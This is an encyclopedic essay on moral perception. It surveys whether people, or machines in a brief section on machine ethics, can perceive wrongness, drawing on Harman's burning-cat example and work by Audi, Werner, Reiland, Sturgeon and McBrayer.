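# Moral witness and moral perception: whether people or machines can perceive that an act is wrong

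## What it means to see that an act is wrong

Moral perception means becoming aware, through the senses, of a moral property of a particular act, person or situation. Philosophers disagree about whether it ever happens. The standard example comes from *Ethics and observation* (1977), in which the American philosopher Gilbert Harman imagines someone rounding a corner just as young hoodlums pour gasoline on a cat and set it on fire. Harman writes that "you can see that it is wrong" without having to work anything out.

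Harman tells the story while asking whether anyone can test moral principles the way scientists test theirs. A person can test some principles by comparing them with her feelings about imagined examples. The principle that one should always choose five people alive and one dead over the reverse fits the case of an emergency doctor who can save either five accident victims or a sixth who is much worse off. It fails when the only way to save five patients is to cut up a healthy man for his organs. The burning cat might be a test against something observed in the world, but Harman goes on to doubt this, since the passer-by's moral upbringing may explain her reaction without any moral fact.

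There are two rival accounts of what happens in her mind. On the perceptual account, her experience of the scene directly justifies her belief that the act is wrong, much as seeing a cat on a mat justifies the belief that it is there. On the inferential account, she perceives only non-moral facts (the youths, the fire, the animal's cries) and infers that the act is wrong by combining them with a moral belief she already holds, such as that causing pain for fun is wrong. Philosophers call such a belief, which links a non-moral feature to a moral one, a bridge principle.

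The speed of her reaction fits either account. Robert Audi, a leading defender of moral perception, accepts in *Moral Perception Defended* (2015) that one belief can rest on another even if the person never runs through the premises. Her reliance on background knowledge also fits either account. Harman points out that even to see children burning a cat, she must know that people pass through childhood and what flesh-and-blood animals, gasoline and burning are. He allows that people make moral observations all the time, if an observation is any opinion that results directly from perceiving something. The dispute is over what supports such an opinion.

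### Three meanings of "seeing a wrong"

A dog that watches someone burn a cat sees a wrong act but does not see that it is wrong. Audi distinguishes perceiving a moral phenomenon, as the dog does, from moral perception. Perceiving a moral phenomenon requires only working senses and an act that has a moral property. Similarly, a person can look at a beautiful painting and miss its beauty.

Like the dog, people often see a wrongful act without seeing that it is wrong. Audi describes a domineering man who, before a meeting, shakes hands with a smaller man of lower social status. An onlooker notices the hard squeeze and the redness it leaves on the other man's hand, but realises only later that she has witnessed an intimidation. A more alert observer might have seen at once that the act was wrong.

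To see *that* an act is wrong, an observer must also have the concept of wrongness, and the act must really be wrong, because nobody can see that something is so when it is not. Audi allows for a state between the dog's and this one. A child too young to have moral concepts might be disturbed to see someone give medicine to a feverish, shivering boy but none to a girl in the same condition. Audi suggests that this felt sense of unfittingness could come before the concept of injustice and help the child acquire it. He offers this as a speculation about development, without experimental support.

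People also say, more loosely, that someone "sees" what is wrong when they mean that she is good at noticing which features of a situation matter morally and how they matter. Philosophers in Aristotle's tradition put this ability, called moral sensitivity, at the centre of moral life. Even a very morally sensitive person could reach every verdict by inference, because she might spot the relevant facts but still need a principle to judge them. She might also notice what matters and fail to act on it. In the parable of the Good Samaritan, a priest and a Levite walk past a wounded man whom the Samaritan stops to help. Audi reads the two as either blind to the moral demand or aware of it and moved by something else, and we cannot tell which from their behaviour alone.

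### Justification without inference

The dispute over the burning cat is mainly about justification, or what makes a belief reasonable to hold. Suppose the passer-by defends her verdict by saying that the act causes needless pain. A questioner can ask why causing needless pain is wrong, and then why she believes her answer. If every belief needs support from a further belief, the chain of reasons either goes on forever or circles back on itself. Foundationalists reject both options and hold that some beliefs have support that does not come from other beliefs. This support is called non-inferential justification, and its most familiar source is sense experience.

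According to the perceptual account, as Erich Jones states it in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception*, sensory experience non-inferentially justifies some moral beliefs. A defender can grant that people learn other moral truths by reasoning or from books. Further information can also undermine the justification that experience provides. In Jones's example, an observer sees a father hug his child, and the hug looks good to her. If she then learns that the man has a criminal record of incest, she may lose her justification for believing that the hug is good.

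Something other than sense perception might end the chain of reasons. Intuitionists appeal to an intellectual grasp of moral truths, like the grasp people seem to have of simple arithmetic, and some philosophers appeal to emotion. So one can accept that moral reasoning starts from beliefs that need no premises and still deny that those beliefs come from the senses.

One motive for the perceptual account is that it explains moral knowledge in the same way as other knowledge. If people learn that an act is wrong in the way they learn that a cat is in the room, moral knowledge needs no special source, and philosophers' replies to general doubts about the senses also apply to doubts about morality. Jones concedes that some rival theories share advantages of this sort, so this uniformity is a reason to consider the perceptual account but not to prefer it to those rivals.

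The other motive is that people without a moral theory seem to have many justified moral beliefs. Most people have never considered a philosopher's thought experiment, and when asked how they know that an act was wrong, they often answer that they saw it. The perceptual account accepts this answer as literally true. It also fits a picture of moral inquiry that Jones draws from the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who holds that singular moral judgments make up a significant part of our most fundamental evidence. For example, someone sees that one father's hug was good, sees other cases like it, and only then concludes that it is usually good for fathers to hug their children.

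This second motive counts strongly against any theory that says moral knowledge requires study. It counts less against the inferential account, since everybody can make inferences without noticing. The ordinary use of "see" is weak evidence against that account too. A woman who finds her husband's coat missing from its hook may say she saw that he had gone out, though she clearly inferred it.

### What kind of property wrongness is

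Whether anyone can see wrongness depends partly on what kind of property it is. Philosophers of perception call colour, shape, depth and motion low-level properties. High-level properties are those beyond these, such as being a pine tree, being angry or being wrong. Philosophers agree that people see a pine's colours and shapes, but they disagree about whether visual experience also presents the thing as a pine or the viewer adds that in thought. Wrongness seems at least as hard a case.

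Moral properties also differ among themselves. Thin ones, such as being good or wrong, only evaluate. Thick ones, such as being cruel or kind, are usually taken to describe as well: to call the youths cruel is to condemn them and also to say something about how they treat the suffering in front of them. Because cruelty has this descriptive side, it may seem a better candidate for something visible than bare wrongness. (Philosophers of perception also use "thin" for the view that experience presents low-level properties only, which is a separate matter.)

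Audi expresses the widely held view that a wrong act is always wrong because of something else about it, such as its being a lie, a broken promise or a stabbing. According to a related principle, supervenience, two situations that match in every non-moral respect must also match in every moral respect. The reverse does not hold, since a lie and a stabbing can both be wrong and have little else in common.

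The moral supervenes on the non-moral, which includes much that an onlooker cannot see. Suppose a film crew burns a lifelike dummy in a scene that looks exactly like Harman's. The two scenes differ both morally and non-morally, but you could not tell them apart by looking. Background knowledge also matters in Audi's example of a visible wrong, in which one person slashes the tyres of another's car. You can see the slashing, but you grasp that it is wrong partly because you already know whose car it is and understand what it means to destroy someone else's property. Any perceptual account has to explain the role of this knowledge without treating it as a premise in an inference.

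About the nature of moral properties themselves, there are several positions:

- Naturalist realists think that a moral property is a natural property, part of the same world as chairs, cars and human actions.
- Non-naturalist realists think that it is objective but irreducible to anything natural.
- Some realists compare moral properties to colours, which they take to be properties that things appear to have to suitable observers under suitable conditions.
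- Anti-realists think that there are no moral properties for anyone to perceive.

Anti-realism, which Harman calls nihilism, has stronger and weaker forms. Extreme nihilists think morality is an illusion that people should give up, as atheists give up religion. Moderate nihilists keep moral language but deny that it describes anything. In their view, someone who says "that's wrong" is expressing a feeling or giving an instruction, so the remark can no more explain what people observe than the cry "Alas!" can.

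A moral realist need not accept the perceptual account. Michael Huemer, a non-naturalist realist, argues in *Moral Knowledge*, a chapter of *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), that moral properties are objective but that we know them through intuition because observation cannot reveal them. The perceptual account depends much more heavily on realism. Its defender can accept that a justified observer may be wrong, since a well-supported belief can be false, but she normally assumes that there are moral facts to be right or wrong about. Audi allows, for example, that an onlooker might see a vigorous exchange that two friends had planned and mistake it for intimidation. This is hard to understand as a mistake about the exchange if no exchange is ever truly wrongful or innocent.

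Audi acknowledges that he assumes moral properties exist. He grants that an anti-realist could redescribe much of his account in terms of moral attitudes, and he responds indirectly by trying to offer a more plausible alternative. That is a fair way to argue, but it means that the feeling of seeing wrongness is not neutral proof that wrongness is there.

### The moral sense

The idea that people sense right and wrong is much older than Harman's example of the cat. Francis Hutcheson, following the Earl of Shaftesbury, developed it in his *Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725) and in a companion *Essay* on the passions (1728), which had vast influence in eighteenth-century Europe and America, according to Aaron Garrett's introduction, *Hutcheson and the Passions* (2002). Hutcheson used "sense" for any settled tendency of the mind to receive an idea from the presence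 of an object, independently of the will. By that standard people have a sense of beauty and a moral sense as well as sight and hearing. His main opponents traced all approval to self-interest, and he answered them with examples. A blow from a neighbour and a falling roof beam may do equal damage, yet people resent only the blow. A bribe may persuade a man to cheat an orphan, but it cannot make him approve of doing so. These examples count against self-interest as the source of approval, but they don't settle whether approval is a kind of perception or a quick judgment. Hutcheson's moral sense also responds to much that people cannot see or hear, such as heroes of remote ages and characters in fiction. Audi, by contrast, rejects any special moral faculty and relies on the ordinary senses, joined to a person's moral sensibility.

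### Witnesses and machines

Harman's passer-by, who sees the cat burn, is a moral witness in the broad sense of someone who perceives a wrong at first hand. In *The Ethics of Memory* (2002), the philosopher Avishai Margalit uses the phrase more narrowly, for someone who testifies to suffering caused by evil after experiencing it or being at risk from it. He points out that a moral person who is a witness need not be a moral witness, just as a nurse who is wet from the rain need not be a wet nurse. The passer-by doesn't meet Margalit's definition, because she runs no risk and may never tell anyone what she saw.

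The question about her also arises in machine ethics, the field concerned with building artificial systems that can make moral decisions. A camera linked to recognition software might detect the gasoline, the flame and the cat. Whether such a system could also detect that the act is wrong depends on what wrongness is and how anyone comes to know of it. If wrongness is some combination of natural features, an instrument could in principle detect it, provided someone could specify the combination. If moral knowledge comes by inference, the system needs accurate information about the scene and sound bridge principles to apply to it. If recognising a wrong takes a moral sense that the machine lacks, it could detect the flames and the cries but would have to rely on someone else's testimony that the act was wrong.

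## How wrongness could be part of what we see

The most ambitious version of the perceptual account is called contentful moral perception. Preston Werner (2023), in *How Naive Is Contentful Moral Perception?*, defines it as the claim that a person can represent moral properties as part of the content of her perceptual experience, along with properties such as shape, colour and pitch. The content of an experience is the way it presents things as being. When you look at a ripe tomato, your experience presents something red and round, and it is accurate only if something red and round is there.

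For Harman's passer-by, this would happen in four steps:

1. Light from the scene reaches her eyes, and her visual system picks up colours, edges and movement.
2. Her experience represents an act: youths are setting fire to a cat.
3. Her experience also represents the act as wrong.
4. On the strength of that experience, she believes that the act is wrong.

An opponent can accept everything except the third step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Phenomenology* describes someone who sees a small child slapped and immediately believes the slap was wrong. Her belief is spontaneous and depends on what she sees, but her visual experience may contain only the slap.

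Defenders insist on the third step largely because of a principle about justification called the matching content constraint. Under this constraint, an experience immediately justifies the belief that p (that is, justifies it without inference) only if p is part of the experience's content. Werner (2019), in *Which Moral Properties Are Eligible for Perceptual Awareness?*, discusses an example from the philosopher Elijah Chudnoff that shows why the constraint is attractive. An oven chimes when it has heated up. Hearing the chime is enough to justify your belief that there is a chiming sound, because the sound is part of what you hear. The temperature isn't part of what you hear, so to be justified in believing that the oven has reached 450 degrees, you must also know how the oven works and what temperature you set.

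If the passer-by's experience contains only colours, shapes and movements, or a burning cat but nothing moral, then the wrongness of the act is like the temperature of the oven. She needs some further belief to get from what she sees to her verdict, as the inferential account predicts. So anyone who accepts both the perceptual account and the constraint has to say that wrongness itself appears in the passer-by's experience. Since wrongness is a high-level property, they must also reject the view that experience presents only low-level properties.

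Someone could reject the constraint instead. Reiland (2021), in *On Experiencing Moral Properties*, notes that many people would grant that we can "just see" that burning the cat is wrong, if this means only that we know it without inferring it or knowing how we know it. A philosopher who thinks any reliable way of forming beliefs can justify them may be satisfied with this sense of "see". But then the observer's belief would be justified by her reliability rather than by how the scene appears to her, and the comparison with seeing a cat on a mat would be much weaker.

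### The method of phenomenal contrast

We can't easily tell what an experience contains just by having it, which is partly why the dispute about seeing pines as pines has lasted. Susanna Siegel, a philosopher of perception, developed an indirect method in which she takes two experiences that plainly differ in phenomenal character (what it is like to have them) and asks what best explains the difference.

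One of Siegel's cases is learning to recognise pine trees. A novice looks at a pine and can't tell it from the trees around it. After someone shows her many examples, she can pick pines out at a glance. When she looks at the first tree again, the light reaching her eyes may be the same, but her visual experience feels different. Siegel's explanation is that the experience now represents the tree as a pine.

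This conclusion depends on ruling out other explanations. The expert might attend to different shapes, such as the clusters of needles, or the difference might be in her thoughts about the tree. Philosophers still argue over these alternatives, so the moral version of the argument starts from a disputed model.

Werner (2016), in *Moral Perception and the Contents of Experience*, compares two people, whereas Siegel compares one person at two times. He draws on psychological research about people who lack emotional empathy, who can work out what others think and feel but feel nothing for them. Reiland, who sets out the argument in detail, calls the typical observer Norma and the one without empathy Pathos. Both watch the youths set fire to the cat, and both understand that the animal is in agony. It seems clear that their experiences differ.

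Werner then has to show that the difference lies in their visual experiences and not only in the accompanying thoughts and feelings, that the two visual experiences represent different properties, and that the property missing from Pathos's experience is a moral one. Reiland finds the last two claims plausible but argues against the first. Reiland states the conclusion in terms of wrongness, whereas Werner refers to badness and assumes that there are moral facts that people can know.

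Werner argues against several rival explanations of the contrast. The first is that Norma judges the act to be wrong and Pathos does not, but the two experiences would still differ if someone had trained Pathos to judge such acts wrong as a matter of general principle. The second is that Norma wants the cat's suffering to end, but Pathos could want that too, for some practical reason, and Norma might not want it if she knew that the burning would prevent a calamity. The third is that Norma has an intuition, a distinct mental state in which the act seems wrong to her. Werner doubts that such states exist, and he thinks it would be odd to explain the pine case by an intuition independent of experience. Reiland replies that many philosophers do explain the pine case by a kind of seeming, though not one independent of experience.

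### Is the difference only emotional?

Reiland's simpler explanation is that Norma feels empathy for the cat and Pathos doesn't. The example stipulates this difference, so nobody can deny it. According to Reiland, Werner overlooks it because he treats emotion here only as raw feeling that isn't about anything, and rightly thinks that emotions are about things. But Norma's empathy can be about the cat without being part of her vision.

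This is a serious weakness in the moral version of the argument. Learning to recognise pines need not involve any strong feeling that could explain the contrast, whereas Norma and Pathos differ in exactly the capacity that produces such a feeling. A fairer comparison would need two observers who feel the same but see differently. Werner's case cannot provide them, because Pathos is defined by a lack of feeling.

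Reiland also argues that moral content in vision would be redundant. On his account, Norma sees the burning and responds with empathy. The act then seems wrong to her, or she judges that it is, and she ends up with the belief. A defender of contentful moral perception has to add that her empathy or judgment also alters her visual experience so that the act looks wrong. The extra step does nothing to explain how she reaches her belief, and her empathy already explains why her experience differs from Pathos's. (Pekka Väyrynen argues along similar lines but explains the contrast by a habitual inference.)

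A defender might answer that the extra step explains why Norma's belief is *justified*. Reiland's argument is about how she arrives at the belief, and a belief can have a clear cause without being justified. This reply has some force against anyone who doubts that feelings can justify beliefs. But it only gives a reason to hope that wrongness appears in experience, since needing a source of justification is not evidence that we have one.

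### Whether wrongness has a look

If people see wrongness, it seems that wrongness should look some way. Huemer and other critics object that it doesn't. They argue that perception can justify a moral belief only if moral properties look some way, that moral properties have no look, and that perception therefore never justifies a moral belief.

The word "look" has several uses, and the objection is much weaker on some of them. We say that a house looks empty when what we can see suggests that nobody is home. In that sense acts often look wrong, and the second premise is false. Jones, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that the philosopher Justin McBrayer argued that the objection fails on each of several such readings. The strongest version he found is about resemblance, and its second premise is that moral properties do not normally look like anything. McBrayer answers that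 many visible non-moral properties also don't look the same to everyone, as when several people look at a car from different positions. If we can see those properties anyway, then seeing something can't require that it look the same to everyone.

However, the critics were using "look" in a phenomenal sense. They deny that wrongness adds anything to what it is like to see the flames and hear the cries. McBrayer's replies concern other senses of the word, so they don't address this claim. To rebut it, a defender has to identify a part of the experience that belongs to the wrongness itself. The obvious candidate is whatever Norma has and Pathos lacks, but that may just be empathy.

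Robert Cowan offers a different reply. He accepts that wrongness has no look of the kind that colours have, but he thinks that less demanding kinds of visual experience could include it. He has two models in mind:

- *Completion.* When a cat stands behind a picket fence, you see only strips of it, but you experience a whole cat.
- *Recognition.* An expert sees a tree as a pine because its look matches a pattern in her memory. Someone with enough moral experience might have a similar pattern for wrongness.

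Reiland rejects both. Completion involves a sense of how a shape continues behind an obstacle, and seeing a wrong involves nothing like that. Recognition works only for things with a typical look. Pines have one, but burning a cat, cheating on a wife and committing corporate fraud have nothing visual in common. Reiland thinks thick properties such as cruelty also lack a typical look. A medieval torturer and a lover who flirts with someone else to hurt you are both cruel, but the two scenes need not look alike.

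A defender of moral perception could appeal to narrower kinds of act, such as beating a helpless person, which may have a typical look. But a viewer who has learned that look has learned to recognise a beating, and we still need to explain how its wrongness becomes part of what she sees.

Reiland thinks hearing what words mean is a better comparison. "Eye doctor" and "ophthalmologist" sound nothing alike but mean the same thing. If we do hear meanings, it must be because our knowledge of the language changes how speech sounds to us. In the same way, an emotion or a judgment could change how the burning of the cat looks. This would be cognitive penetration, in which a person's other mental states influence her perceptual experience. On this model, a defender of moral perception can deny that we can experience only properties that have a look.

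Reiland considers this the only plausible model, but many philosophers deny that we hear meanings at all and think that we only understand them. Justification is also a problem. If the burning looks wrong to Norma because she already believes that hurting animals is wrong, her experience plausibly gives her no better support than that earlier belief did. Werner calls moral perception "impure" when it depends on earlier moral beliefs in this way and "pure" when it doesn't. Only the pure kind would allow all moral knowledge to start from experience.

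### Audi's theory of perceptible wrongs

Audi accepts that wrongness has no sensory look but denies that this stops us from perceiving it. He distinguishes *perceptual* properties, such as colour, shape and motion, from *perceptible* ones, which we perceive by perceiving something else. He compares this to action, where we can greet someone by raising a hand but don't raise the hand by doing anything else, so raising it is a basic action and greeting is not. Similarly, we see a tree by seeing its shape and the colour of its leaves, and we don't see these by seeing anything else. According to Audi, we see a wrong by seeing the non-moral properties that make the act wrong.

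But seeing those properties is not enough, as the example of the dog watching the burning cat showed. Audi adds a felt sense of connection between the wrong and the properties that ground it. In one of his examples, a man deliberately spills hot tea on his wife's hand because she embarrassed him. An onlooker sees the spill and feels disapproval or revulsion. Audi thinks this response can be part of the perception itself when it combines in the right way with what she sees. He compares this to hearing a melody in the wind blowing through open drain pipes, which takes ordinary hearing and some musical sensibility but no extra sense organ.

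We also should not expect this moral element to work like a picture or a map. You can work out a box's shape and size by touching it in the dark, and you could map the food parcels an aid agency has laid out for hungry families, but you could not map whether the distribution is just. Audi points out that nobody expects a picture when the perception is not visual, as when we hear a lie or feel a stab in the back.

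Audi's theory has the advantages of answering the objection about looks directly and making room for background knowledge. The onlooker's understanding of marriage and retaliation affects how she responds to the spill, but she doesn't use it as a premise. Audi also has an argument against treating her response as a hidden inference. Antti Kauppinen, in a review of Audi's book *Moral Perception* (2013), explains that if we perceive only the most elementary properties, we must also infer that a person is angry from her red face and her screaming. Most people would rather say that they can see anger.

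Kauppinen doubts that seeing wrongness is enough like seeing anger or a smile. A furrowed brow manifests anger, and a certain arrangement of the face constitutes a smile. But unless wrongness simply is some natural property, which Audi does not assume, the act's other properties make it wrong, which is a different relation. Seeing what makes something the case is not always a way of seeing that it is the case. A person's anger may depend on what is happening in her brain, but nobody sees that she is angry by looking at a brain scan. Nor is it enough for wrongness to be reliably linked to properties we can see, since someone who sees only a ship's wake does not see the ship.

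The felt sense of connection is also hard to characterize. Audi says that it may be emotional but need not be. Kauppinen thinks it sounds a lot like a feeling, and suggests that the onlooker may just see the act and become indignant, or see it and then intuit that it is wrong. Audi argues against identifying moral perceptions with emotions, but Kauppinen finds his arguments inconclusive. (Some philosophers hold that emotions are themselves a form of perception.) The question matters because of the matching content constraint. The felt sense can put wrongness into the content of the onlooker's perceptual experience only if it is part of that experience and not a reaction to it. Reiland raises the same doubt about Norma's empathy.

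### Which moral properties we could perceive

Even if people can perceive some moral properties, wrongness may not be one of them. Chudnoff argues that perception alone can give someone knowledge only if it makes her aware of whatever makes her belief true. A person who sees a car beside a fire hydrant is perceptually aware of the car, the hydrant and the small gap between them, but not that the car is parked illegally, because that also depends on the law, which she cannot see.

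Werner agrees with the general idea and proposes a more exact test, which he calls counterfactual strengthening. You are perceptually aware of a property only if no change to a fact outside your perceptual field could have removed the property while leaving your experience exactly the same. He considers only the nearest possibility in which the outside fact is different, not far-fetched ones. It would be too strict to require that no experience without the property could be indistinguishable from yours. By that standard nobody ever sees a cat, because someone could put a perfect model of one on the mat.

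A light could flash whenever a cat is lying on a mat a hundred miles away. The light might be more reliable than your eyes, but you wouldn't see the cat by seeing the light, because the cat could leave without changing what is in front of you. By contrast, Werner can see that his cat, Zooey, is a cat. Being a cat depends on genes and ancestry that nobody can see, but if those had been different, Zooey would probably have looked different or not existed.

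Werner then applies the test to moral properties. An act is wrong *all things considered* if it is wrong once everything relevant has been weighed. A *pro tanto* property, such as the badness of pain, counts for or against something but can be outweighed. Here are his main results:

- **Wrongness fails.** The children may be burning the cat because someone reliable told them that thousands of people will die if they don't. An onlooker could not see this, and it could mean that the act is not wrong.
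- **The badness of the cat's pain passes,** provided that people can perceive pain in others. Nothing outside the onlooker's view could take away the pain without changing what she sees and hears.
- **The badness of widespread income inequality fails,** because what makes it bad is spread over a whole society.
- **Reasons for action vary.** Suppose a child is drowning while someone sits by the pool with a magazine. If her job is to watch the child, then a person who couldn't swim would probably not be sitting there, so her reason to help passes the test. If she is a stranger, she might be unable to swim and look exactly the same, so it fails.

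One objection to the verdict on wrongness is that children who burned a cat to save thousands of lives would probably look grim, and an onlooker might notice. But the children might not know they were saving anyone, and if unseen consequences can affect whether an act is wrong, the verdict still holds. Werner admits that his results depend on the moral theory one accepts. An absolutist holds that some kinds of act are wrong whatever the circumstances, so on her theory an onlooker may be able to see everything that makes the act wrong. Some particularists would reject Werner's account of pro tanto badness because they deny that any feature always counts against an act.

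If Werner is right, Harman's sentence about the cat is not literally true in its usual sense. The passer-by could see that something bad is happening, but to know that the act is wrong she must also know that nothing outweighs the badness, which she can't see. Passing the test doesn't show that she perceives badness, because Werner presents the test only as a necessary condition and leaves the objections about looks and causes to other work.

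### Whether experience could reveal moral authority

Morality seems to have an authority that etiquette lacks. Someone who doesn't care about etiquette may have no reason to put the salad fork outside the dinner fork, as etiquette requires, but someone who doesn't care about cruelty still has reason not to be cruel. Many moral realists accept this difference but find it hard to explain how anyone knows about it. In his 2023 paper, Werner asks whether this knowledge could come from perception.

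His answer depends on how experience relates to the world. According to representationalists, an experience of a notebook is like the sentence "There is a notebook on the desk", which is about a notebook but doesn't contain one. Naive realists think that when you see a notebook, the notebook itself is part of your experience. Heather Logue combines the two ideas. She calls a property *Kantian* in an experience if features of the perceiver mostly determine what the experience is like, and *Berkeleyan* if the property itself mostly does. You can learn that a property is present from either kind of experience, but you can learn something about what the property is like in itself only from a Berkeleyan one. For example, you may learn that a shade of red is a colour by seeing it.

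If moral authority belongs to the nature of moral properties, then a Berkeleyan experience of badness could reveal that badness deserves weight in anyone's deliberation. Werner finds some support for this in how philosophers describe moral experience. Maurice Mandelbaum, for example, wrote of an "objective" demand that people feel as independent of their preferences. Werner also considers whether Berkeleyan experience would explain why a decent person moves at once to save the cat, but he thinks other explanations work just as well. He finds no special reason to think we need such experience to have thoughts about moral properties at all.

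Werner regards his conclusion as tentative and acknowledges two difficulties. The first is that people often disagree about morality, so many apparent perceptions of authority must be illusions that feel the same as genuine perceptions. He replies that a naive realist already holds that genuine perception can give knowledge even when an illusion would feel the same. The second, bigger difficulty is cognitive penetration. If a person's beliefs or emotions make an act look wrong to her, she contributes most of the experience's character, and the experience is Kantian. Werner suggests that she might learn to perceive moral properties without such influence, or that the influence might help her detect a property whose authority she then experiences directly. But if Reiland is right that moral properties can enter experience only through cognitive penetration, the first suggestion fails and Werner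 must rely on the second, which he admits may seem ad hoc.

Mandelbaum's description also fits awkwardly with Werner's earlier results. Mandelbaum was describing the feeling of obligation, and an obligation that holds all things considered fails Werner's test for what people can perceive.

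## Whether moral facts can cause or explain what we see

A person who hallucinates a cat seems to see a cat, but she doesn't see one, because no cat produced her experience. Similarly, even if the burning looks wrong to Harman's passer-by, she sees that it is wrong only if its wrongness is connected to her experience in the right way. Harman doubted that any such connection exists.

### Harman's explanatory challenge

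In *Ethics and observation*, Harman compares the passer-by with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." Like her, he judges at once and draws on what he has learned. Harman then asks what we must assume to explain why each of them made the judgement:

1. A judgement is evidence for a fact only if that fact helps to explain why someone made the judgement.
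2. To explain the physicist's judgement, it is reasonable to assume that a proton really passed through the chamber and caused the trail, and not just that he had a certain training.
3. To explain the passer-by's judgement, we need to assume only that youths are burning a cat, that she sees them do it and that she has a certain moral outlook. We don't need to assume that the act really is wrong.
4. So the physicist's judgement is evidence for the proton, but the passer-by's judgement is not evidence for any moral fact.

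Harman accepts that the principle that causing unnecessary suffering is wrong might explain why the act is wrong, but he argues that it doesn't explain why the passer-by *thinks* it is. Physical theory does explain what the physicist thinks, because it explains the proton, which explains the trail he saw. Harman considers a possible exception, in which the youths burn the cat precisely because doing so is wrong. He answers that their belief that the act is wrong, rather than its actual wrongness, explains why they do it.

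Harman thinks morality also lacks the indirect support that mathematics gets from observations. Nobody is in causal contact with the number 12, but scientists use mathematics to explain what they observe. In his view, no explanation of an observation ever needs a purely moral assumption.

Harman does not conclude that there are no moral facts, and he admits that the first step is too strong as it stands. Facts about the average American never explain what we observe about a particular American, yet we have evidence for them because they consist of facts about individual Americans. We could have evidence for moral facts in the same way if they consist of facts that do explain observations. Cline (2015) points out in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin* that Harman himself adopts such a view. His challenge is therefore most serious for people who think moral facts are something over and above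 non-moral facts.

### Sturgeon's reply

In the 1980s the philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts do help explain moral judgements. He proposed a test. If an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact, that fact would still have held if the assumption had been false. Suppose that what the youths did had not been wrong. Because the moral supervenes on the non-moral, they would have had to do something different, such as pouring water on the cat to clean its fur. The passer-by would have seen a cat having a bath and would not have thought anything was wrong. So her judgement depends on whether the act is wrong.

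One objection is that she would still have judged the burning wrong if it had been exactly as it was but burning cats were not wrong. Sturgeon grants this, according to notes on his paper from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), but says that the physicist is in the same position. If vapour trails had nothing to do with protons but the physicist's theory implied that they did, he would still have thought, "There goes a proton." Each judgement passes the test if we rely on our background beliefs and fails it if we suppose that those beliefs are wildly mistaken, so Harman has not found a problem that is special to ethics.

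Harman answered in 1986 that someone who thinks wrongness has no effects could accept everything Sturgeon says about the bath. If a steam train had not been giving off smoke, it would not have been moving, because its fire would have been out, but the smoke doesn't drive the train. Harman wanted a believable account of how wrongness makes a difference to the observer. A physicist can give such an account for the proton, which ionises the gas along its path so that droplets form there. For the cat, Sturgeon can point to the flames and the animal's pain, but Harman had already counted those as non-moral facts.

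Sturgeon and other Cornell realists also offer moral explanations of other events, such as that racial oppression caused political instability and protest in apartheid South Africa. They think that moral properties consist of non-moral ones, but that no non-moral description can replace a moral one. They compare oppression to pain. Many different states of the nervous system can amount to pain, so an explanation that mentions pain captures something that a description of one such state would miss.

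Some critics reply that the underlying facts provide the whole explanation. Judith Jarvis Thomson, for instance, argues that when we explain something by someone's rudeness, it is really due to the descriptive features that make the behaviour rude. But by that standard psychological states and DNA would explain nothing either, since physical facts underlie them too. Cline thinks this is a good answer to the critics and takes a different approach. He grants that oppression causes protest but questions whether "oppression" is a moral term in the sense that matters. According to Pekka Väyrynen's theory, thick words such as "oppressive" and "kind" only describe, and the condemnation or praise comes from attitudes that speakers share. If so, the Cornell realists' best examples are not moral explanations unless moral properties reduce to descriptive ones, which the realists deny. They would have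 to rely on thin properties such as goodness and wrongness, where their explanations are least plausible. Cline assumes Väyrynen's theory without fully defending it, and admits that it is controversial.

The dispute is still open. Majors (2007), in *Moral explanation*, argues that moral properties are indispensable in explanation, while Brogaard and Slote (2022), in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*, offer new arguments against Cornell realism. Sturgeon seems right that Harman can't establish his contrast just by imagining that our moral beliefs are false. But even if Sturgeon's allies are right about apartheid, the example does little to support the perceptual account, because oppression could cause protest over many years without wrongness affecting what a passer-by sees in a moment.

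### The causal objection and McBrayer's answer

Harman's challenge is about evidence. A related objection is about perception itself, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it as a short argument:

1. To perceive a property, one must stand in the appropriate causal relation to it.
2. Nobody ever stands in that relation to a moral property.
3. Therefore nobody perceives moral properties.

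The first premise is plausible because it separates seeing from hallucinating. McBrayer argues that the second premise is false on each of the main realist views of what moral properties are.

Suppose first that wrongness is like colour. When you look at a brown chair, other properties of its surface affect your eyes, and the brownness itself may not. You still see that the chair is brown, because those properties both make it brown and make it look brown. In the same way, the features of a father's hug could both make it good and make it look good.

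Harman had already rejected the comparison with colour. We say that a thing looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue, and replacing "yellow" with a description of the thing's surface would be very cumbersome. By contrast, he thinks it is always more accurate to explain a moral judgement by the observer's moral outlook than by what is actually right or wrong. The comparison also needs to specify whose reactions count. A brown chair is one that looks brown to people with normal eyesight in daylight. If wrong acts are those that look wrong to most people, then burning cats would not be wrong in a society that enjoyed it. If they are those that look wrong to people with good moral judgement, the comparison cannot help until we know what good moral judgement is.

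McBrayer's answer is simpler if wrongness is a natural property, because it can then affect us as other natural properties do. But we would still have to say which natural property it is. Harman thinks this is easy for some evaluations. A good watch, for example, is one that keeps accurate time and otherwise serves the relevant interests. But in the case of the healthy man whose organs could save five patients, his interests conflict with theirs, and it is hard to say what natural fact makes it wrong to kill him. Harman thinks such an account is possible but would be complex and vague. He rejects one popular argument against it, that wrongness can't be a natural property because people can always sensibly ask whether an act with that property is wrong. Someone ignorant of chemistry can sensibly ask whether water is H2O, even though water is H2O.

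Moral perception is hardest for McBrayer to defend if moral properties are non-natural and cause nothing. He argues that the objector really wants a guarantee that our perceptual beliefs don't match the moral facts by accident, and that a connection can be non-accidental without being causal. Supervenience provides such a connection, because the natural features of the burning ensure that it is wrong. Anyone who sees those features is therefore causally related to something that cannot occur without the wrongness.

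This rules out one kind of accident but leaves the most important kind, in which the observer's belief is right by luck. If seventeen coins are lying on a table, the number of coins must be prime, but a person who calls it prime because he likes the pattern is still right by luck. Supervenience likewise ties the burning to its wrongness, but it doesn't tie the observer's belief to that wrongness. Someone brought up to enjoy such things would see the same flames and approve. McBrayer also has to assume that people can see supervening properties, which his opponents deny. So for non-natural properties, his answer moves the puzzle from the causal relation to the observer's response without solving it.

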